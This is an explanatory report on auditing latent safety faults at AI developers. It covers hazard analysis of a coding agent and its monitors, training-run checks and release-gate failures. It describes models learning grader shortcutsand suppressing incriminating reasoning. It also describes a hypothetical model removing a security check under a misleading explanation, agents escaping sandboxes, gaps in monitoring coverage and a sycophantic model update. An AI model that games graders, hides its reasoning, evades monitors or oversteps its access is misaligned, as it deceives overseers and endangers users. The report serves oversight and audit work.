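The imaginary developer's design seems to include the hazard of automated filtering, since two automated stages filter the monitoring data before a person sees any of it. The design may still be reasonable, because people could never read all the data. But an auditor should ask how much the filters discard and whether anyone reads a sample of it.

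Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as "safeguards must match the capabilities of the model in use at all times". Further constraints apply if this one fails. Someone must detect the mismatch and then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. If harm has already occurred, the developer must halt the model, audit what it did and repair the damage. These constraints are worth checking separately, because a developer could calibrate its safeguards carefully before each release and still have no way to notice a mismatch afterwards.

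The second step is to draw the control structure. Carlucci and colleagues drew a small one. Its controllers are a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent, and the process they ultimately affect is the codebase. The engineer directs the agent and the agent changes the code, so the agent is both a controller and under the control of others. The drawing includes seven kinds of command, such as the safety team shutting down a running copy of the agent or replacing its output with that of a more trusted model.

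In the third step, the analyst asks how each command could cause a hazard. A command can do so in four ways: nobody gives it when it is needed; someone gives it when it is harmful; it comes too early, too late or out of order; or it stops too soon or continues too long. One unsafe control action in the analysis is a shutdown that comes after the agent has produced harmful output.

Carlucci and colleagues left the duration column blank for all seven commands. This is reasonable for a shutdown, which happens once, but less so for a permission change, since temporary access can easily outlast its purpose. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) had singled out timing and duration errors as potentially the hardest to overcome, because people and AI systems can act at such different speeds. An auditor who reuses the table should fill in that column.

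The fourth step is to find loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action or hazard could come about. Carlucci and colleagues followed a scheme by John Thomas, an MIT engineer, whose aims in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025) include helping beginners who get stuck and making gaps easier to find. The scheme has four classes of scenario, which the late shutdown can illustrate:

| Class of scenario | How a shutdown could come too late |
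|---|---|
| The controller has correct information but acts wrongly | The safety team sees the problem but must wait for a committee to approve the shutdown |
| The controller has wrong, missing or late information | The warning sits in a queue |
| The command is correct but does not get through | The agent has moved to another server, and the command goes to the old one |
| The command gets through but does not have the intended effect | Other automated systems have already picked up the harmful code |

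A language model generated about 250 scenarios this way, and another copy of the model grouped them into 35 broader types. The warning, the committee and the shutdown command might each work as intended but together take too long.

The 30-minute delay before human review shows how this could happen. The delay starts when the agent's interaction ends, and the imaginary developer gives its agents some tasks that last hours or a whole day. If an eight-hour run counts as one interaction and the agent does something harmful after the first hour, a person might not look at it for another seven and a half hours. Sandboxes and filters that block individual actions could still stop the harm, but an auditor who saw only the 30-minute figure would greatly overestimate how quickly people can intervene.

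Other scenarios stem from management decisions. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, analysed an AI agent that runs research experiments inside a developer and might try to leak secret code. In one of his scenarios, the responsible team detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because of pressure to finish important research. The team wrongly believes that extra monitoring will be enough, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule research managers. Mylius started from a published safety case sketch for the same agent and identified several factors that the sketch had not made explicit. This is only mild evidence for STPA, since the sketch was not presented as exhaustive and, as Mylius concedes, other systematic methods might have found the same factors.

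### An illustration: approving a new model for internal use

The seven commands do not include the decision to let employees use a new model, although this decision could change the risk from all seven. To apply the steps to this decision, suppose a developer wants its engineers to switch from Model A to Model B for coding. The loss to avoid is people losing control of the company's infrastructure, and the hazard is that the safeguards do not match Model B's capabilities. The controller is the executive who approves internal use, and who receives test results and incident reports as feedback.

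| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The executive withholds approval for Model B, which corrects a dangerous fault in Model A, so engineers keep using Model A |
| Given when harmful | The executive approves Model B although the monitor often misses its harmful actions |
| Wrong time or order | The executive approves Model B before anyone has tested the monitor on it |
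| Wrong duration | A temporary approval expires, but engineers go on using Model B |

In one possible loss scenario, the executive approves Model B on 1 June for 14 days, relying on a report that the monitor caught 96 of 100 harmful actions planted as a test. The figure is accurate, but the test used actions produced by Model A. The monitoring team plans to repeat the test on 10 June but postpones it because of a product launch. The approval expires on 15 June, but the software does not withdraw access automatically and nobody is responsible for doing so. On 24 June Model B submits a change that removes a security check blocking its task, with the explanation that the check was redundant. The monitor gives the change a low risk score. A reviewer finds the explanation convincing and approves the change, which allows agents to alter a live system without permission.

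The auditor would request records that can contradict each other:

| Record | What the auditor would look for |
|---|---|
| Approval | Who approved Model B, for how long, and on what evidence |
| Monitor's test report | Which version of which model produced the planted actions |
| Usage logs | The first and latest use of Model B, compared with the dates of the approval |
| Monitor's change history | Whether anyone adjusted the monitor for Model B |
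| Past withdrawals and drills | Whether staff have ever removed a model from internal use, and how long it took |

An auditor who arrived on 16 June would find a test report for the wrong model and engineers using Model B without a valid approval. Both latent conditions were present eight days before Model B removed the security check. Interviews alone might not reveal either one, because the executive believes the monitor has passed its test.

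### How safeguards weaken during ordinary work

Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to look for hazards in a developer whose controls all work as designed. According to *Introduction to FRAM*, the analyst describes the system's essential functions, checks that the description is complete and consistent, considers how each function can vary, and works out how the variations could combine. Finally, the analyst looks for ways to monitor or damp these combinations. The analyst can describe a function by up to six aspects: its input, its output, the conditions it needs to start, the resources it uses, what controls it, and its timing. Functions are connected when the output of one becomes, for example, an input or control for another.

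The coding agent and its surroundings became six functions:

| Function | Who or what performs it | Ordinary variation |
|---|---|---|
| Develop software with the agent | Engineer | Instructions may be detailed or terse, and approvals careful or automatic |
| Write and run code | AI agent | Code may be sound or subtly wrong, sometimes with a misleading explanation |
| Integrate changes into the codebase | Automated checks and human reviewers | Reviews may be thorough or cursory |
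| Monitor the agent | Automated monitor and human analyst | Warnings may be wrong, missing or late |
| Provide computing power and infrastructure | Platform engineers | Treated as stable |
| Set policies and permissions | Safety team, leadership and security staff | Treated as stable during one task, but able to drift over months |

Analysts using FRAM normally assume that technology varies little compared with people. Carlucci and colleagues had to drop this assumption for the agent, because its output varies as much as a person's but at machine speed.

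The analysis found four patterns that could weaken control. One is correlated drift, a slow common-cause failure in which the same pressures loosen several safeguards over the same months. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged as the volume of code grows. For example, if reviewers have 40 hours a week for 80 changes, they can spend 30 minutes on each. If agents raise the number to 240, reviewers have ten minutes for each, although nobody has relaxed the review policy. Deleting a monitoring rule is particularly hard to judge, because one that has never caught anything may be useless or the only defence against something rare.

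Replacing an agent's model can immediately create a mismatch with its monitor, because the agent's behaviour changes while the monitor still suits the old model. The example of Models A and B shows this pattern, which is probably the easiest of the four to audit because it leaves a record of dates and version numbers.

The codebase can also come to reflect the agent's own judgements. The agent reads existing code before it writes more, and a growing share of what it reads is code, tests and documentation it wrote itself. Human reviewers use the same material to decide what looks normal. If the agent consistently overlooks one kind of fault, its tests may miss it too. An auditor could ask what proportion of the tests for security-critical code the agent wrote, and have an engineer write some new ones without looking at the existing tests.

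The last pattern is anchoring. The agent submits its code together with an explanation. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code does what the agent intended, and can easily forget to ask whether the change should happen at all. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this affects even careful reviewers with plenty of time. A developer could measure the effect by planting faults in a set of changes, showing half of the reviewers the code without the explanation, and comparing how many faults each half finds. Removing explanations altogether would prevent reviewers from noticing mismatches between what an agent claims to have done and what it did, which are a useful warning.

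The patterns overlap with the STPA results, whose 35 types of scenario already include people who trust the agent too much and people who grow used to warning signs. FRAM's main addition is to direct the analyst to how the safeguards change together over months. Carlucci and colleagues also discarded two patterns. One involved the agent leaking data through side effects of its work, which they judged unrealistic given the assumed safeguards, and the other turned out to be ordinary software quality management.

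### Indicators of a weakening safeguard

A safety policy can show that a safeguard exists, but not whether it is getting weaker. Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose that developers regularly disclose operational measurements. Each could mislead an auditor who sees only a single headline number:

| Indicator | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agent activity that monitors cover | Activity that nobody watches | The uncovered part may be the riskiest |
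| Delay between alert and intervention | Safeguards too slow for the agent | An average hides the slowest cases |
| Volume of agent-written code relative to reviewers' capacity | Reviews becoming hurried | Some changes need far more attention than others |
| Quality of a sample of reviews | Reviewers approving without real checks | Reviewers may take more care if they know which cases are in the sample |
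| Number and age of exceptions to permissions or sandbox rules | Temporary access becoming permanent | Staff may renew an old exception under a new date |

OpenAI reports monitoring about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but even with coverage that high, it matters which traffic is missed. At the imaginary developer, the unmonitored traffic is concentrated in custom and local set-ups. An auditor should not treat it as a random sample of harmless work, because an unusual set-up might also have unusual permissions.

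Averages can also hide long delays. If staff respond to 99 alerts in ten minutes each and to one after three days, the median delay is ten minutes and the mean is about 53 minutes, but the alert that took three days could be the one that matters. An auditor should ask for the whole distribution of delays and the reasons for the longest ones.

Carlucci and colleagues do not set levels at which any indicator should cause concern, and such levels would be hard to justify at present. An auditor can still compare a developer's indicators with their own earlier values. If the typical age of an exception has risen from two weeks to five months, for example, the developer should be able to explain why.

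Publishing a detailed list of sandbox exceptions would help attackers. Carlucci and colleagues recommend publishing totals or redacted figures and giving the complete data to a designated auditor in confidence.

### How much weight the findings can bear

The hazards and patterns are candidates for investigation. Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that any of them occurs in practice, and that their results depend partly on their own judgement. They worked only from documents, which matters most for FRAM because it relies on observing real work. Documents can show that the monitor's score may arrive after a reviewer has approved a change, but not how often that happens or whether reviewers wait for the score when a change looks risky.

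FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately adapts its behaviour to avoid detection. None of the four patterns requires such an agent. STPA can include a deceptive agent, and Mylius's analysis has a scenario in which the agent persuades a human auditor that malicious work is trustworthy. However, including such a scenario does not establish how likely deception is.

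The use of language models is another reason for caution. Carlucci and colleagues reviewed the models' output, but they warn that using models may have skewed which scenarios they considered and does not guarantee full coverage. Checking 250 scenarios for errors is also much easier than noticing that one is missing.

They did not rank their findings, because estimates of likelihood and severity would need operational data that developers do not publish. This is honest, but it leaves an auditor with eight hazards, 35 types of scenario and no indication of where to start. Mylius's partial solution is to choose the loss that matters most and examine only the unsafe control actions that could lead to it. The analyst still has to draw the whole control structure first, and the choice of loss rests on judgement, although that judgement is at least explicit.

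### The cost of doing it inside a company

Mylius argues that STPA takes less work than its reputation suggests. His main evidence is a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If part-time means half-time, the pilot took five months of one engineer's work, which is very little for a frontier developer.

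The evidence is encouraging but not independent. John Thomas, who co-wrote the report on the pilot, also wrote the *STPA Handbook* (2018) with Leveson. The claim about prevented incidents is a judgement made in hindsight, and the pilot did not involve a frontier model.

The time an analysis takes could be a bigger obstacle than its cost. A developer may replace its main model during a five-month analysis, and some conclusions would be out of date before they were written down. Mylius argues that much of an STPA is reusable. Models change more often than the people who can approve, pause and monitor them, and a control structure shows which commands a change affects. This seems right for questions of authority and communication, but less convincing for the claim that a particular monitor works, which someone must test again for each model.

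Mylius recommends that a developer assign one or two people to a single threat for a first trial. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method within a few weeks. The team would interview the staff who know the system, draw the control structure, and list unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. They would then compare the list with the hazards the company had already found by other means, and record the time spent. The comparison is the most valuable part of the proposal. Carlucci and colleagues plausibly argue that tests of a model alone would not have revealed their findings, but they did not compare their methods with a simpler search of the organisation. An experienced engineer might have found many of the same weaknesses in a week of interviews.

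## How are dormant faults found in training runs?

A hazard analysis gives an auditor a list of possible faults, and a training run is a good place to check for some of them because it produces so much evidence. The developer has the data, the graders' code, and the scores and transcripts of the model's attempts. But nobody can read millions of transcripts, so the auditor needs a specific check for each kind of fault.

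| Point in the run | Latent condition | Check that could expose it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Material from a flawed older model | Trace a sample of items back to their origin | Source and version of each dataset |
| Task quality | Tasks that nobody can complete honestly | Have a person attempt a sample | Solutions, and notes on where they failed |
| Graders | Full marks for bad work, or none for good work | Submit work of known quality | Score for each planted item |
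| Reward hacking | A shortcut that the model has begun to use | Read attempts from tasks where scores jump | Score histories and dated transcripts |
| Access to the model's reasoning | A grader that reads what it should not | Change only the reasoning and grade again | Exact input to the grader, and paired scores |
| Isolation | An unintended route out of the training environment | Have people and models try to get out | Network settings and test results |
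| Logs | Missing or altered records | Carry out known actions and look for them | Independent counts of the same actions |

### Data and tasks

Provenance, the record of where data came from, matters because developers train new models partly on the output of older ones, so a flaw can pass from one model to the next. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, gives an example in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. If one model learns to leave things out of its chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, a later model whose training starts from examples of that reasoning could inherit the habit. Redwood also warns that if the same process generates both training tasks and honeypots, which are tests that give a model an apparent chance to misbehave, the model may get better at recognising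 tests.

An auditor can pick an older model with a known flaw and ask staff for every dataset it helped write and every grader that relied on it. The auditor can ask the same about the process that generated a safety test. If staff cannot answer, the missing record is itself a latent condition.

Tasks can be faulty too. The instructions may leave out something the grader requires, or the environment may lack a file that any solution needs. The simplest check is to have a competent person attempt some of the tasks without seeing the expected answers.

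The measured defect rate depends heavily on which tasks an auditor samples. Suppose a developer has 1,000 tasks, 50 of them impossible, and the model fails 200 tasks, including those 50. About 5% of a random sample should be impossible, compared with about 25% of a sample from the failures. Sampling the failures finds more impossible tasks per hour of work, but 25% would overstate the rate for the whole set by a factor of five. It also misses tasks that are easy to cheat on, because those are among the model's successes. An auditor should therefore sample both failures and successes. Defect rates from public tests also depend on how the tasks were sampled, and they are a poor guide to a developer's private training tasks, which other people wrote and checked in other ways.

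### How a faulty grader teaches a model to cheat

An impossible task lowers the model's score in a test, but it can do more damage in training, because cheating may be the only way to earn a reward. For example, if the grader gives full marks whenever the test program finishes without an error, the model can earn them without solving the task. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each task, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. If some attempts pass by cheating and the rest fail, training makes cheating more likely.

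1. On an easy task, the model makes eight honest attempts and all of them score 1. None is above average, so training changes nothing, and the grader appears to work.
2. On an impossible task, eight honest attempts all score 0. Again training changes nothing.
3. The next time the model meets the impossible task, one of its eight attempts happens to end the test program early and scores 1. The average is now 0.125. The shortcut is 0.875 above it, and the seven honest attempts are 0.125 below. Training makes the shortcut more likely and the honest approaches slightly less likely.
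4. The model starts to use the shortcut on tasks that it can solve honestly only half the time. The shortcut beats the average there as well, so it spreads.
5. Staff see the average score rise, as they had hoped.

None of these steps sets off an alarm, because a high score doesn't show what the model has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a well-known example in which an AI agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run right rather than to look for the coin, and the two habits earn the same score until someone moves the coin. The equivalent test for the programming grader is to give the model tasks on which stopping early earns nothing and see whether it still stops early.

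Testing the grader before the run takes less effort. Fifty deliberately bad solutions, including empty programs and programs that stop early, would probably expose this fault in minutes. The auditor should also submit correct solutions in unusual styles, because a grader that rejects good work makes shortcuts relatively more rewarding. Planted solutions only cover cheats that somebody thought of, so the auditor needs score histories as well. If the pass rate on a task jumps from zero to 90% within a short stretch of training, the model may have acquired a real skill or found a trick. Reading a few attempts from either side of the jump will often show which, and is much more informative than reading the same number chosen at random.

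Staff who find a shortcut can correct the grader, penalise attempts that use the shortcut, or both. Redwood Research warns that selecting against the hacks people observe, as penalties do, may push a model towards hacks they are less likely to notice. If detected cheating falls from 5% of attempts to 0.1% after a penalty, the model may be cheating less or may have switched to a method the detector misses. A second detector that was not used in training could help staff tell which has happened.

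### When graders read the chain of thought

Developers monitor the chain of thought (CoT) because a model may write down that it intends to cheat. If a grader scores this reasoning during reinforcement learning (RL), training can teach the model to omit the incriminating parts and misbehave anyway. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that the company had a policy against such grading for this reason but did it by accident. Anthropic has disclosed similar accidents. In the table, an episode or trajectory is one complete attempt at a task.

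| Models | Share of training exposed | How the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (earlier error) | Under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training | Anthropic reported it in the model's system card, the public report that accompanies a release |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | About 8% of episodes | Anthropic reported it in a risk update on Mythos Preview |
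| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini | 1.5% of trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking | A new automated system scanned past training runs |

The Anthropic figures come from Redwood Research's two accounts. The second, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, also gives the OpenAI percentage.

These accounts support only minimum estimates of how long the faults went unnoticed. Anthropic's larger error lasted long enough to affect three models. OpenAI's scan found accidental grading in models the company had already released, going back to GPT-5.1 Instant. One was GPT-5.4 Thinking, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March.

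Redwood Research argues that reading exactly what the graders received for 100 random attempts would probably have revealed Anthropic's larger error. The arithmetic supports this, since a random sample of 100 is almost certain to include an exposed attempt if 8% of attempts are exposed. The chance falls to about 78% at an exposure rate of 1.5% and about 1% at 0.01%. At the lowest rate, an auditor would need roughly 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of including an exposed one. The sample must also cover every kind of task. According to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Redwood's article, the exposure occurred in computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering environments. If that is right, an auditor who sampled only programming tasks would have found nothing.

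Redwood adds that whoever reads the sample must know that graders should not see the reasoning. This knowledge can't be assumed. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4, also had its reasoning exposed to graders, apparently because the company had not decided whether to avoid this. For the later errors, Redwood speculates that many teams were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that noticing the larger error should have taken one person a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are an outsider's guesses, but even ten times as much work would be small for a frontier developer.

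Redwood also suggests a check that can be automated at scale. Software takes a finished attempt, replaces the model's reasoning, leaves its actions and answer unchanged, and sends the attempt to the grader again. Some graders give the same attempt different scores on different runs, so the auditor first measures how much scores vary without any replacement. A larger difference after the replacement means the reasoning affects the score. Using replacement text that admits to cheating makes a change in score more likely if the grader can read the reasoning. A grader that receives the reasoning but nearly always ignores it could still pass, so someone should also inspect the grader's input.

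Testing the finished model is a weaker substitute for finding the exposure before the run, because it leaves auditors to estimate effects that are hard to measure. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well people could monitor the affected models, but acknowledged that it could not rule out such effects. Redwood Research mostly agreed and gave an example. If a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the exposed attempts, and the grader marked down only those, the model could learn to stop mentioning the desire while every average stayed the same. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the marked-down attempts would be about 15 in every million (Redwood's multiplication gives a figure ten times too high). Redwood considers this suppression plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%.

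The percentages in the table describe one fault at two companies that looked for it and disclosed what they found, so they are not a general defect rate for training environments. Redwood notes that Anthropic did not rely much on the chain of thought for its safety claims, and does not treat the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work. Still, the errors show that a fault can get through several rounds of training at a company whose staff know about the danger.

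### Isolation and logs

A model that learns to write software has to run programs during training. An unintended route out of the sandbox where those programs run is a latent failure condition, and a more capable model is more likely to use it successfully.

OpenAI tightened its isolation after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The changes included stricter network limits, fewer permanent permissions and the removal of shared services that might be vulnerable (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). An auditor should treat any shared service as a possible source of common-cause failure.

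On 20 September a model in training reached the live internet through a network misconfiguration, either one that remained from earlier or a new one. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. An auditor who had approved the network in August would have needed to test it again after each change to the settings and with each more capable checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training.

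The auditor should also time a complete emergency stop. OpenAI's August targets allowed an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause, with 30 minutes to issue an alert and another 30 for staff to establish whether it was false. IT之家 reports that by November OpenAI had a control that stops further output within 35 seconds of a command. That is an improvement, but deciding to give the command could still take most of the hour.

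Nearly every other check relies on logs, so a gap in them can hide faults anywhere in the run. Researchers from Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers found a weakness that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its safeguards in live use, but they had not verified the fixes.

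An auditor can have an agent carry out 1,000 harmless, numbered actions and count how many reach the monitor, then try to edit a stored transcript. The two tests detect different faults, because storage that prevents editing protects a record only after it arrives. Developers also have a financial reason to trim coverage, since monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security. The auditor should therefore repeat the count after any attempt to save money.

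### OpenAI's guidelines as a checklist

OpenAI has proposed many of these checks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and expects its guidelines to change. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside the company or by customers.

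The first column below summarises the technical items reported by The Indian Express and the management items in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The other columns show what an outsider with access could verify and what would still depend on OpenAI's intentions or judgement.

| Guideline | What an outsider could verify | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training datasets with AI agents and manual review | Review records, and the quality of a fresh sample | Whether later datasets get equal care |
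| Tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment | Scores for planted cheats | Whether the model has learned cheats nobody planted |
| Track whether models recognise tests, and set levels that block progress | The levels, when staff set them, and the measurements | Whether leaders will stop a run that exceeds them |
| Hide the chain of thought from automated graders | Graders' inputs, and scores after a change of reasoning | Whether new environments will follow the rule |
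| Attack the sandboxes, the infrastructure and every service a model could touch | Which systems staff tested, with which checkpoint, and what remains open | Whether a stronger model would find more |
| Store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them | Storage settings, and an attempted edit | Whether every action reaches storage |
| Monitor live for misaligned actions, meaning those that go against the developer's intentions | The share of planted actions the monitor catches | The share it catches of unfamiliar actions |
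| Alert a person on call, and pause the run if nobody responds in time | An unannounced drill | Whether people who do respond will decide well |
| Let several senior leaders review the safety case, each with a veto | Names, written authority and past vetoes | Whether a leader would use the veto before a major launch |
| Hold leaders of training accountable in performance reviews | Review criteria and completed reviews | Whether this changes their decisions |
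| Identify every later use of a misaligned model's output | A trace for one model, checked against other records | Whether removing the output removes its effects |

An outsider without access can verify almost none of this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, reports that the company has introduced safety cases, trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. These measures are more definite than the September proposals, but they are still self-reported.

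The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess the claim that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers. Apollo is due to receive relevant training data, checkpoints and records of changes made during training. These are the right materials for finding a faulty grader, but whether Apollo can reach a sound conclusion would depend on which runs and environments it could examine.

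Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a safety case must argue that the system is safe enough and justify why the evidence is sufficient. A checklist of good practices does neither, even if every item is ticked. For example, a developer could tick the item about hiding the chain of thought from graders because company policy forbids them to read it, but some of OpenAI's graders were reading it despite such a policy.

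A safety case would need a claim that someone could test, such as "no grader in this run responds to the model's reasoning". The claim might cover the 400 environments in use on 1 March. As evidence, staff could inspect the exact grader input in each environment and repeat the altered-reasoning test on 50 attempts from each. They would also have to state how large an effect the test could miss, and why an effect of that size would be acceptable over the whole run. The claim would lapse as soon as anyone added an environment or changed a grader.

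## How are dormant faults found in release and live service?

After training, the developer decides at the release gate whether to offer the model to customers. Once the model is live, staff keep changing its instructions, tools and hardware. An auditor therefore needs to know how the developer makes release decisions and whether the evidence behind an old decision still applies to the current system.

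### What goes into a release decision

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company checked a model before full release in spring 2025. Automated tests measured abilities such as maths and coding. In "vibe checks", experienced staff talked to the model to judge how it behaved. Safety tests looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users. Finally, in an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model, and staff compared their reactions with reactions to the old one.

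A bad result on the main safety tests could stop a launch, but staff used results on deception and hallucination (invented facts) mostly to track progress. An auditor should ask early which tests can block a release, because even a good test is not really part of the release gate if it can't.

Developers now collect more evidence about how their models behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers whether the model obeys restrictions, whether it deceives users and how well people can monitor it. It also includes tests by Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

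OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels. It also commits the company to record why it considers a risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. An auditor can check whether any of those conditions has since occurred. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has an oversight role. However, OpenAI wrote in November 2026 only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so an auditor should find out which decisions went to the group and who signed the others.

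OpenAI's framework calls for a holistic judgement, based on all the evidence, of whether a model has reached a risk threshold. This is reasonable because no single test is reliable enough to decide alone. But it means that good results from one kind of evidence can outweigh a warning from another.

### Testing whether the gate ever stops anything

Suppose a developer made 40 releases in two years and the final review approved all of them. The approval rate alone can't show whether staff fixed every problem before the review or the review never stops anything.

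Starting from warnings is more informative. The auditor searches test reports, meeting notes and messages for every concern someone raised before a launch, and finds out what happened next. Suppose 12 of the 40 releases had such a warning. In five cases staff delayed the launch and fixed the problem, in four a named manager gave a reason for going ahead, and in three nobody replied. The three unanswered warnings deserve the most attention. For the four overruled ones, the auditor should check that the manager wrote down the reason before the launch.

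The auditor should take the list of releases from the servers' records, because a release that skipped the gate may be missing from the gate's files. The list should include small updates. The auditor should also ask separately for candidates that never launched, since a working gate should have blocked some.

Auditors can't learn from past decisions about problems that nobody noticed. To test whether reviewers would catch such problems, a developer could train a model with a known flaw, such as excessive flattery, and submit it for review among the ordinary candidates. A few people would know about the exercise and make sure the model could not reach customers. If the reviewers approve the model, the auditor has found a weakness in the review process without harming anyone. If they catch the flaw, that would be little evidence that they would catch others.

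### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The main dormant condition was that no release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. This gap did little harm while training kept the behaviour in check. The trigger was an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy.

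OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the updated model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the expert testers' impressions and the quantitative results, and it launched the update.

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to win users' approval would tend to do well on it. This is a common-cause failure, and an auditor could have spotted it by comparing the signals used in training with those used to approve the release.

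The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That figure is only an upper limit on the number of people affected.

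An audit could plausibly have found that a test for sycophancy was missing. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. An auditor could have listed the behaviours the Spec discourages and checked whether each had a launch-blocking test. This would probably have exposed other gaps too, but the discussions among staff were a reason to give sycophancy high priority.

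OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' findings, to let some users try releases early, and to publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

In August and early September 2025, faults in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse. The table summarises Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are versions of Claude.

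| Fault | Dormant condition | Trigger | Scale | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | A routing error from 5 August, which at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests | A routine change on 29 August to the way servers share traffic | 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August | Corrected routing, from 4 September |
| Stray characters appeared in answers | No release test for out-of-place characters | A faulty server setting on 25 August | Some requests to Opus 4 and 4.1 for four days, and to Sonnet 4 for nine | Return to the old setting on 2 September, and a new test |
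| The likeliest next word sometimes vanished | A compiler bug behind a workaround from December 2024 | New code in late August that removed the workaround | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for some Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 requests | Return to older code, then a more exact calculation |

The compiler bug is the clearest latent condition of the three. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. To write each word, Claude's software calculates how likely each possible next word is and picks among the most likely. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely word occasionally disappeared from the candidates, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in a fast, approximate method of finding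 the most likely words.

An auditor could list every workaround in live service and ask engineers to remove each one on a test copy. This might have exposed the bug, but it could also have missed it, because the bug appeared only with certain settings and could come and go depending on whether engineers had debugging tools on.

The routing error caused some harm from the first day, so it was not fully dormant. The deeper weakness was that Anthropic did not continuously test the quality of its live service. Its usual checks, which included benchmarks, safety tests and trials with small groups of users, missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and early complaints looked like normal variation.

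An average score can hide a fault like this. Suppose a model scores 80% on a 500-question test when the questions go to the correct servers and 60% when they go to the wrong ones. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong servers, the expected score drops by 0.16 percentage points. Even if 16% do, it drops by only 3.2 points, which could be due to chance on a test of this size. A test sent only to the wrong servers would show the full 20-point drop, so an auditor should ask for separate results from each group of servers.

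The fault also affected people unevenly, which averages hid. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go to the same one. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

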